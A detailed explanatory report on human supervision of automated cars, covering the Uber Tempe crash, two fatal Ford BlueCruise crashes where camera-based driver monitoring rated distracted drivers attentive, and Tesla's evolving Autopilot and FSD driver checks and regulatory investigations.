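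When Vasquez looked up, the car was about 18 metres from the pedestrian and needed about 20 to stop, so even an instant response would have been too late. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, but the final alert came only a fifth of a second before impact.

Tempe police concluded that the crash was "entirely avoidable". Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, disputes this in *Death By Uber Part 2*. He explains that the police drove the car slowly toward an officer standing in for Herzberg, and the driver could see the officer from 194 metres away. The police reduced this to 44 metres, which the car would cover in 2.2 seconds, to allow for the driver's knowledge of the test and for differences between people. Green objects that the officer stood where Herzberg had been about 3.4 seconds before impact.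 When the car was 194 metres away, nearly ten seconds before impact, she would have been farther to the left and possibly out of sight.

Green applies the same reductions to the NTSB's figure of 107 metres and gets about 1.25 seconds of warning, too little for many drivers. This calculation is weak because 107 metres was the car's distance from Herzberg when its sensors first detected her, and nobody established it as the limit of what a person could see. Green argues more convincingly that the reaction times the police allowed, 0.6 to 1.25 seconds, leave out the time needed to detect a pedestrian approaching from the side. Even without that extra time, a driver who first noticed Herzberg at 44 metres and took 1.25 seconds to brake would have reached her position at about 24 km/h. The NTSB's more careful conclusion, that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash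 or reduce its severity, fits the evidence better than the police verdict.

### One operator instead of two

When Vasquez began training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, and the other recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. That September and October, Uber installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and the company had the driver do both jobs. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that some staff heard the software had improved enough to need only one person, while others heard that Uber wanted more miles for its labour costs. Uber denies that cost was a factor. Managers were pressing operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week.

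Uber's change from two operators to one removed a person who might have noticed a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. It also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road at the tablet. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that companies typically use a lone operator only with more mature software. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives to say that operators were damaging cars nearly every other day. He urged them to put the second operator back.

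The work was also repetitive. Vasquez had completed the 18-kilometre route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. One operator in Pittsburgh told Wired that it had been easier to concentrate in the early days, when the cars misbehaved often. Koopman and Osyk's model predicts this, though one worker's recollection is weak evidence. Google had already seen attention lapse in 2013, when it let employees commute in self-driving prototypes and told them to watch the road. They typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, and Google ended the trial within weeks.

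Uber had a camera pointed at every operator but seldom checked the footage. Its managers said they made random checks, but these usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phone use. Company policy called for dismissal, but Uber dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine. Two of those dismissed told Wired that they would not have taken the photographs they were fired for if a colleague had been in the car.

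Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. The recording from that night shows that she looked down toward the bottom of the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

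Uber's training prepared operators for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians routinely. The company therefore knew about the hazard, but it had not programmed the software to expect it and had disabled the Volvo's emergency braking, which left the operator to prevent a collision.

### The criminal case

Arizona prosecutors announced in 2019 that they would not charge Uber. Vasquez's prosecution for negligent homicide began on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. She faced four to eight years in prison if convicted.

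The prosecution based its case on the backup driver's duty to watch the road. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that her personal phone had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

Vasquez's lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone on her right knee, while the programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. In *Death By Uber 1*, Green reports her account that she was only listening to the programme, and treats the messages as part of her job. But she had told the NTSB in 2018 that she was attending to the tablet, and its records showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Uber's policy also banned phone use. Reading work messages would be a more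 sympathetic motive, but it would still have taken her eyes off the road.

Vasquez's lawyers also blamed Uber for sending her out alone, and said that a crash was a matter of "not if but when". In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, though the defence had asked for six months without supervision. The court could later reclassify the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial resolved the dispute over what she had been looking at.

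### The operator's failure and the company's

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter "automation complacency", the agency's term for overreliance. The other contributing factors were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. But the NTSB also called long periods of distraction a typical effect of overreliance, and said that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

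In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that this reasoning contradicts the verdict, because if distraction is a normal result of the job, the cause lies with whoever designed the job. Green thinks the NTSB followed a tradition in accident investigation of singling out the last person who could have changed the outcome. Green would look instead at who had the most time and knowledge to prevent it, and points to Uber, which had months and ample resources compared with Vasquez's few seconds. Green also holds Herzberg largely responsible, because she could have waited for a gap in the traffic.

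Part of Green's defence of Vasquez depends on describing the car as Level 3, which would entitle its supervisor to expect a timely takeover request. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* uses the same classification. But the NTSB described the system as intended for Level 4. Regardless of the level, Uber required its operators to watch constantly, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Vasquez was not allowed to wait for an alert, although she may have come to expect one after months of uneventful driving.

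Green goes too far in treating distraction on this scale as inevitable. Reminders improved attention in the Volvo experiments, at least over half an hour. Vasquez had good reason to know that she was breaking the rules, and she broke them for a third of the trip. But the same experiments strengthen the case against Uber, because a simple alert when she looked away could have interrupted her long before the crash. Replacing her with someone more conscientious would have helped less than it seems, since some of the Volvo drivers crashed while watching the road. Vasquez's responsibility for her own conduct doesn't excuse Uber for running a test programme in which one person's lapse could kill someone.

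### Selecting, watching and limiting test operators

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 under new rules. These rules date from 2018 and 2019, and developers may manage their operators differently today.

| | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Monitoring of attention | Occasional review of video | Camera that sounds a chime after several seconds of looking away and notifies a supervisor |
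| Longest time driving | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
| Compulsory break | After 4.5 hours | After 2 hours |
| Top speed while testing | 72 km/h (45 mph) | 40 km/h (25 mph) |

Before the crash, Uber selected operators mainly on age, driving experience and traffic violations, then gave them at least three weeks of training with written and driving tests. None of these criteria measured how well a person could stay attentive. After the crash, Uber's new programme included at least 30 hours of instruction, covering distraction, fatigue and communication between the two operators, and required recertification every year. Employees also had to sign the phone policy separately and could ask for testing to stop if they had a safety concern.

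Bringing back the second person helps less than simple arithmetic suggests, because both people watch the same reliable car and are likely to relax together. If each missed 28% of failures independently, both would miss only about 8%. The person in the passenger seat also has to record events on the tablet, and must warn the driver of any failure, which uses up some of the time available to intervene.

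The lower speed is a more reliable improvement because it does not depend on anyone's attention. At 40 km/h, the car would need about 7 metres to stop. With the same 74 metres of clear road, an operator would have six seconds before the brakes had to engage, instead of 2.6. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay.

Pennsylvania, where Uber resumed testing, adopted guidance in 2018 that required either a second operator or enhanced training for a single operator at speeds above 25 mph. By late 2019, every developer testing there used two people, according to the NTSB. Arizona still allowed companies to test with one operator, as Uber had done in Tempe.

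## Two Ford BlueCruise crashes and the limits of driver monitoring

Ford sells the public BlueCruise, a hands-free form of partial automation (Level 2) for mapped motorways. A camera checks that the driver is watching the road, a safeguard similar to the attention alerts that Uber adopted after the Tempe crash. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 115 km/h, and three people died. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from the cars' data. The monitoring software had classified each driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact.

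### How the camera measures attention

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether a driver is attentive, and issues alerts if not. Some carmakers have inferred attention from the turning force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel, as Tesla did in the cars whose crashes the NTSB investigated earlier. In hands-free mode, BlueCruise instead uses a camera on top of the steering column to film the driver's face. From head position and eye direction, software estimates whether the driver is looking at the windscreen, the only zone that counts as watching the road, or at another zone, such as the central screen, the instrument panel, a side window or a footwell.

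Ford defines distraction as looking away for more than five seconds without a break. The alerts then build up in steps.

| How long the driver has looked away | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Shows a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime, but leaves out the chime if the driver is looking at the panel |
| 8 seconds, if the driver is looking at the panel | Adds the chime |
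| Longer | Sounds a continuous alert and adds one that the driver can feel |
| Longer still | Brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane markings |

The five-second count resets whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the windscreen for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for an hour without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time. At 120 km/h, the car would travel more than 160 metres during each look away. Ford requires a longer look at the road after some alerts, such as one for looking at the floor, but told investigators that such cases were unusual.

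The camera system checks only for distraction. Ford did not design it to detect drowsiness or drink.

### Why neither car braked

Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that this was deliberate. At long range, the sensors can mistake a road sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing would endanger the traffic behind. Uber had delayed its emergency braking for a similar reason.

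The car also has automatic emergency braking, a separate system that works at any speed above 3 mph but brakes only when it detects a hazard with high confidence. Ford said it did not expect current camera and radar systems to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary car at motorway speed in the dark.

The driver was thus the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stopped car on a fast road at night. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit on braking for stationary vehicles. Drivers would not learn of it from experience either, because they can go for years without meeting a car stopped in a motorway lane, and BlueCruise slows for moving traffic every day. They therefore had good reason to expect the car to brake, although Ford knew in advance that the system could fail to do so without alerting them.

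### San Antonio: five seconds, glance by glance

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions shown on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. Its driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for intoxication, though the NTSB could not determine why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible from about 400 metres away. At 74.7 mph (120 km/h), the Ford's driver had about 12 seconds to respond. A driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes.

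The monitoring system alerted the Ford driver for looking away 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. It recorded his gaze five times a second for the last five seconds before the crash. The distances below assume a constant speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | For how long (seconds) | Distance covered (metres) | Distance to the Honda at the start (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
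| 5.0 | Central screen | 1.4 | 47 | 167 |
| 3.6 | Road | 0.4 | 13 | 120 |
| 3.2 | Central screen | 1.6 | 53 | 107 |
| 1.6 | Road | 0.4 | 13 | 53 |
| 1.2 | Central screen | 1.0 | 33 | 40 |
| 0.2 | Road | 0.2 | 7 | 7 |

The driver watched the road for one second out of five, and neither he nor the car braked or steered. The monitoring software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because no single look away was long enough to count as inattention. Each look at the screen was also shorter than two seconds, the maximum that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recommends for a glance at an in-car device.

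When he first looked up, 120 metres from the Honda, he could no longer stop before hitting it. Braking as hard as in the earlier examples, the car needed 80 metres to stop, and it would travel another 57 in the 1.7 seconds an alert supervisor would take to notice and react. To stop in time, he had to notice the Honda from at least 137 metres away, about 4.1 seconds before impact, but he was looking at the screen then. If he had recognised the danger as soon as he looked up, braking would still have cut the impact speed to about 54 km/h, and he might have steered round the Honda.

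A 0.4-second glance gives a driver little chance of recognising an unexpected danger. The NTSB cites a 2019 laboratory study by Wolfe and co-workers, in which half of the road videos contained a hazard. Younger viewers could spot it 80% of the time after seeing as little as a quarter of a second of video, and older viewers after just under half a second. In a 2022 study by Kosovicheva and co-workers, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers of brief clips missed 57% of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. The two studies differ in other ways, but they suggest that how rare hazards are affects what people take in from a glance as well as how often they look.

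The alert came 8 seconds before the crash, when the car was 267 metres from the Honda. That left almost four seconds more than an attentive driver needed to notice the Honda and stop. Three seconds after the alert, the driver was looking at the screen again. He may have looked up and mistaken the Honda for a moving car, since the image of a distant car grows slowly and the road was nearly empty. He told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all." As on the Volvo test track, prompting a driver to look at the road did not ensure that he understood what was there.

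The NTSB attributes his inattention to overreliance. He had owned the car since it was new, had nearly 12,000 miles on it, and seemed to understand how BlueCruise worked, so more instruction might not have helped. The only image the camera saved, from two seconds before impact, shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. But he was looking at the screen then, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue.

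The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, during which the car would have travelled 470 to 670 metres. The agency added the four seconds in the table to the two looks that had set off the alerts, each of which lasted at least five and possibly eight seconds. But an alert comes at the end of a long look, and the look that caused the first alert began 34 to 37 seconds before the crash, so only its last second falls within the final 30. The recorded looks therefore total 10 to 13 seconds in that period, or about 330 to 430 metres of travel. He may also have looked away at times the car did not record.

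### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Her car hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h), and both other drivers died. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the monitoring system had alerted her for looking away. For the last five seconds, it recorded that she was looking through the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence.

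An image from two seconds before impact shows the driver facing forward with her eyes open, holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators tested how the system would treat a phone in that position by having another driver look at one in a similar Mach-E. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the software recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the dashboard, just below the glass, it correctly recorded that he was looking away.

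The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot film anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze and assumes that nothing blocks the view. A phone on top of the wheel lies in almost the same direction as the road behind it, so the software can mistake looking at the phone for looking at the road. In Philadelphia, the system probably recorded the driver's glances incorrectly in this way. That mistake is harder to correct than the one in San Antonio, where the system recorded the glances accurately and a different rule could have made better use of them.

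The NTSB considers phone use likely, but it could not examine the phone, and the records show no call or text at the time of the crash. The driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimates from a hospital test three and a half hours later that her blood alcohol level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Her blood also contained the active ingredient of cannabis, though the amount does not establish whether it was still affecting her.

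At 71 mph, she had much less time to react than she would have had at the 45 mph limit, which was in place because of roadworks. The road curved, so the Elantra came into view only about 160 metres away. An alert driver would have needed about 126 metres to notice it and stop from 71 mph, with one second to spare, but only 63 metres from 45 mph, with nearly five seconds to spare. The actual margins were smaller because a car ahead blocked the view until it swerved round the Elantra, and nobody knows exactly when it swerved. Her car's collision warning and emergency braking would also have been more likely to help at the lower speed.

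Ford's cars have a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and she probably did. Even with the feature on, drivers can set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, which would have allowed 65 mph in the roadworks.

The San Antonio crash is therefore the clearer test of driver monitoring. The driver appeared sober, was only slightly over the speed limit and could have seen the hazard from far away. In Philadelphia, even if the camera had recognised the phone, the driver would still have been drunk and travelling 27 mph over the limit.

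### Adding up the glances

Software can also add up the time a driver spends looking away. Euro NCAP, a European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, awards points for this. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) says a warning should be triggered by a single look away lasting three to four seconds, or by shorter looks that add up to 10 seconds within any 30. Carmakers may propose other ways of detecting repeated glances.

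Each time the San Antonio driver took a long look away from the road, the single-look rule would have warned him one or two seconds sooner than Ford's system did, or 33 to 67 metres earlier. It would not have warned him in the last five seconds before the crash, when his longest look away lasted 1.6 seconds.

For the 10-second rule, suppose first that he looked back at the road as soon as each alert sounded, and that nothing reset the count. If both long looks lasted five seconds, the total reached 10 seconds at the second alert, 8 seconds before impact. If both lasted eight seconds, it reached 10 about 14 seconds before impact, when the car was 470 metres away and the Honda had not yet come into view. In either case, his brief looks up would not have cleared the total, so it would have stayed at 10 seconds or more until the crash. Software using this rule would have classified him as distracted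 during the five seconds in which Ford's software classified him as attentive.

If he watched the road for a couple of seconds after the second alert and this reset the count, the count would have reached only four seconds before impact, too few to trigger a warning under the 10-second rule. The car's records are not enough to determine which of these happened.

The result depends heavily on how long the driver must look at the road to reset the count. The NTSB describes Euro NCAP as requiring two seconds, but the protocol gives no number and requires only that the driver look for long enough to "fully interpret the road situation". Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the carmaker declares its own reset time, and the laboratory tests the car with shorter looks at the road. With a two-second reset, a driver could alternate between 2.9 seconds on a screen and 2 seconds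 on the road, looking away 59% of the time without triggering either rule.

Another warning might not have helped much in San Antonio, where the driver had already received two in 21 seconds. Ford's system treated each warning separately, so the second was no stronger than the first. Euro NCAP does not require warnings to grow stronger either. It also lets carmakers suppress distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged one, provided the car adjusts its safety systems when the driver is distracted. The adjustment includes triggering the collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier. That adjustment would have made no difference in San Antonio, because the car never called for emergency braking.

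A system that passed the protocol might still have missed the phone in Philadelphia. Euro NCAP tests whether a system detects a phone held toward the upper left or right of the steering wheel, or in front of the windscreen to one side. It excludes the central area of the driver's view, where looking at a phone is hardest to distinguish from looking at the road. The Philadelphia image does not show exactly where the phone was relative to that area.

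### What the ratings leave out

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published tests for partial automation in March 2024. According to the NTSB, the tests cover how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it responds to a driver holding a phone-shaped object, and whether a driver can fool it, for example by hanging a weight on the steering wheel. Euro NCAP's monitoring points also apply to ordinary driving.

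The NTSB notes that the institute and Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other carmakers' systems, though they disagreed about some of the same vehicles. These ratings show only that BlueCruise did better than its rivals. Neither organisation tests how adaptive cruise control responds to traffic, whereas Euro NCAP began to do so in 2024, including with stationary cars. American buyers can therefore learn from these ratings how well a car monitors their attention, but not which hazards they will have to handle themselves.

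The institute also compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. Partial automation did not lower the crash rate. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

Better steering may even make the driver's job harder. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, who found that drivers did considerably more non-driving activities when using a carmaker's newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption than its older one. This real-road evidence supports the pattern in Koopman and Osyk's model, although the study measured distraction, not missed failures. Fuchs and colleagues (2024) found the reverse effect when they made it easier for drivers to steer along with the system. The car kept to the centre of its lane less precisely, but drivers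 stayed more involved. This method requires drivers to have their hands on the wheel, so it can't be used in the hands-free mode that was active in both crashes.

### The recommendations and Ford's position

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. For the San Antonio crash, it listed the car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor, and for the Philadelphia crash, Ford's loose control of speed. It did not include the monitoring system among the causes of either crash, although it found that the system does not effectively prevent distraction.

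The agency made six new recommendations in March 2026.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Ford | Warn drivers about accumulated short looks away, distinguish a phone from the road, and time alerts to keep looks away short |
| Ford | Keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding |
| NHTSA | Require monitoring that meets the same three aims in all new cars with partial automation |
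| NHTSA | Require these cars to record how the automation and its alerts were working |
| NHTSA | Require these cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes |
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines on partial automation, covering maximum speeds and ways to keep drivers engaged |

Both recommendations to Ford apply to its new vehicles, so they would not change the cars already on the road. During the investigation, Ford defended its approach to stationary vehicles, telling the NTSB that it weighed the risk of false alarms the same way as the rest of the industry.

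The recommendations on data address a basic obstacle to judging any of these systems, which is that carmakers can be slow to learn of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the investigators. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, while Tesla, whose cars send it crash data, reported 2,439. Much of that gap probably reflects how the companies find out about crashes, so the totals can't be used to compare how well their drivers supervise.

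The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. It classified the response to its recommendation on recording data as unacceptable from the day of issue, because the recommendation replaced requests from 2017 that the government had not acted on. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring such recording. The NTSB first asked for performance standards for driver monitoring in 2020. NHTSA presented early results of its research in November 2025 but had not proposed a standard by the time of the report.

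A separate US rule would make the driver's attention less critical. From September 2029, most new cars must be able to brake in time to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the brakes must come on but need not prevent the crash. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

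## Tesla's supervised driving system as it improves

Ford limits BlueCruise to mapped motorways, but Tesla lets customers use partial automation (Level 2) on almost any road, including city streets with cyclists and pedestrians. It has offered two such systems. Autopilot, the older one, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also follows a route, changes lanes, makes turns and stops at traffic lights. Tesla improves both through software updates, so owners supervise a system that keeps changing after they buy it. Tesla has also changed how it checks that drivers are paying attention.

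### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot originally judged a driver's attention by checking for the slight turning force that hands apply to the steering wheel, and it warned the driver if it found none. Cristovao, in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*, puts the interval between checks at around 30 to 60 seconds. A car at 30 metres per second travels 900 to 1,800 metres in that time. The system could warn an attentive driver whose hands were still, and could fail to warn one who was reading a phone with a hand resting on the wheel.

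NHTSA investigated Autopilot crashes from 2021 to 2024. It found that in 59 of them the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Five seconds was enough for the alert driver in the earlier truck example. The agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that people could use so freely.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads, to strengthen those checks, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 recounts in *大量特斯拉车主开着FSD在路上睡觉 美众议员致信交通部要求制止* (2026). The recall was a software update. After further crashes, NHTSA opened a second inquiry in 2024 into whether the update had worked.

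### From the steering wheel to the cabin camera

In January 2023, Tesla planned to let experienced users of the FSD test version switch off the steering-wheel reminder, according to OECD's *Tesla to Allow Disabling of FSD Steering Wheel Safety Feature* (2023). The larger change came in May 2024 with version 12.4, which relied mainly on a camera inside the car to judge attention, Electrek (2024) reported.

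According to the release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, the camera could replace the steering-wheel check only if the cabin had enough light, the driver's eyes and arms were clearly visible, and the driver wasn't wearing sunglasses. Otherwise the car went back to checking the wheel. A driver could dismiss a warning by immediately looking back at the road.

After this change, drivers no longer had to keep proving that their hands were on the wheel, but the check on their attention became stricter, because a camera can catch someone reading a phone with one hand on the wheel. The Volvo track experiments suggest that little was lost by dropping the hands check, at least for hazards that the car fails to brake for. Tesla's camera, like Ford's, cannot show whether a driver has understood the danger.

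Tesla's instructions still differ from car to car. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the manual for older Model S cars, tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. Tesla tells Dutch owners of the Model 3 to remain attentive and ready to take over, and explains that it monitors them with the cabin camera.

Drivers of the older cars who keep ignoring warnings lose the system for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. If they still do not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. After three strikeouts, Tesla suspends the driver's access for a week. But it forgives a strikeout after three and a half days without another, so a driver who got one every four days could have about 90 in a year without being suspended. Taking over voluntarily does not count against the driver, which is sensible, since penalizing it would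 teach drivers to hesitate.

In the manual, Tesla also warns drivers never to "make assumptions and predict when and where" FSD will stop at a junction, which many will find impossible. Pipkorn and colleagues attribute late reactions to people continuously predicting what the car will do from what it has done before. A driver who has watched FSD stop at several hundred red lights cannot help expecting it to stop at the next one.

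Some drivers stop supervising. NBC News identified 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. The videos cannot show how common this is, but they are evidence that driver monitoring can fail even when the driver's eyes are closed. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited them in September 2026 when he asked NHTSA to act. He also asked whether the monitoring still works if something covers the camera or the driver wears sunglasses or a hat, according to 凤凰网.

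### Texting at the wheel

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was almost comfortable letting people text while the car drove. He expected to allow it within a month or two, after looking closely at "the safety statistics". On 4 December, an X user asked whether the latest version, 14.2.1, already permitted texting. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, notes that texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state and that Tesla's own Model Y manual forbids using handheld devices while Autopilot is on.

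Because the permission depends on traffic, drivers must also judge the traffic, which can change while they are typing. The Ford driver in San Antonio crashed even though traffic was light.

Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, pointed out to Rogelberg a flaw in Musk's plan to consult the statistics first. Allowing people to text changes how the driver and the car work together, so safety assessments made under the old rules no longer apply. A low crash rate could come from a good system, good drivers or both.

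Suppose, using invented figures, that FSD makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and that drivers who watch the road correct 99% of these errors. One error then goes uncorrected every million miles. If drivers who text corrected only 80%, one would go uncorrected every 50,000 miles, a twentyfold increase with the same software. The rate of one per million miles would therefore not be a good reason to permit texting, because it depends on drivers watching the road.

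### Offering automation to a drowsy driver

In 2025 Tesla prepared a feature that would suggest turning on FSD when a driver seemed drowsy or drifted out of the lane. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to the company that the feature could promote the system to people unable to supervise it. She also feared that the suggestion would encourage overreliance and imply that the car could drive safely without continuous monitoring.

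Topka asked Tesla to confirm that drivers still had to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention at all times, and to explain how this requirement fitted with the new feature and its public statements. She quoted a statement from 8 August 2025 that an upcoming update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and mentioned another from two days later that promised fewer reminders. She gave Tesla until 30 September to respond.

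The feature may make a drowsy driver who is going to carry on anyway safer by keeping the car in its lane, because drifting off the road is an immediate danger. But the same steering removes a sign that the driver is in trouble. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, and here the fault would be in the driver. Someone who might have pulled over after crossing a lane marking could instead keep going and become drowsier while the car stays in its lane. Suggesting a stop would avoid this problem.

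Advertising FSD to older people raises a similar conflict. Musk has said that it "enables safer mobility" for them, and one advertisement features a 93-year-old. But Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's fine print still requires the driver to watch the road. The people who could benefit most from help with driving may be the least able to notice an error and correct it within a second or two.

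### Red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating whether FSD breaks traffic laws. Rogelberg reports that the agency cited six crashes, four with injuries, and 18 complaints from owners whose cars had run red lights or swerved into other lanes, including oncoming lanes.

An error at a red light leaves little time for correction, because the car's behaviour looks normal until it should have started braking. Suppose that FSD approaches at 50 km/h and usually slows gently, by 2.5 metres per second every second. It would then begin braking about 39 metres before the line. Full braking needs only 14 metres, so the driver has 25 metres, or 1.8 seconds, to notice that the car is not slowing and apply the brakes fully. The alert driver described earlier could do this, but probably not after giving the car one more second to start braking.

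### Fog, glare and late warnings

Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras to see the road. Glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. Tesla therefore added software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, that is meant to detect when this happens and warn the driver.

NHTSA has doubts about how well Tesla's supervised driving system works in poor visibility. Four crashes in such conditions prompted the agency to open an investigation in October 2024. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that could lead to a recall, according to Newsday (2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By the time of the upgrade, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to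 study six more.

In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect that common conditions were impairing the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The engineering analysis is about whether the car detects poor visibility and alerts the driver early enough. How early is enough depends on the car's speed and what the driver is doing. At 30 metres per second, the alert driver in the truck example needs 115 metres to react and stop, a distance the car covers in 3.8 seconds at constant speed. If a warning comes one second before impact, the car is 30 metres from the obstacle and the driver is still working out what is wrong.

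Drivers can see fog and take over without waiting for a warning. But an owner whose car has handled low sun every morning for months has learned not to treat glare as a reason to take over. Glare may also keep the driver from seeing the road, which leaves both the driver and the car less time to respond to a hazard.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash happened. In April 2025, it announced a way of processing camera signals that it said eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. Newsday reported that the update would have prevented those three crashes, a stronger claim than the one in NHTSA's records.

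Even on the stronger reading, six of the nine crashes would still have happened. NHTSA also suspects there were more crashes than it knows about, because limits in how Tesla recorded and labelled its data prevented a consistent search for them.

### How drivers change with use

Field trials of about a month give some idea of how attention changes as drivers get used to partial automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to 20 volunteers, ten of whom drove a Volvo with automatic steering and speed control. After a month, these ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The exact ratios are uncertain with only ten people, but a half-hour experiment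 cannot show how behavior changes over weeks.

In a later study by the institute, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The drivers soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated. The warnings may have trained them to pay attention, or they may only have learned how to satisfy the steering-wheel check.

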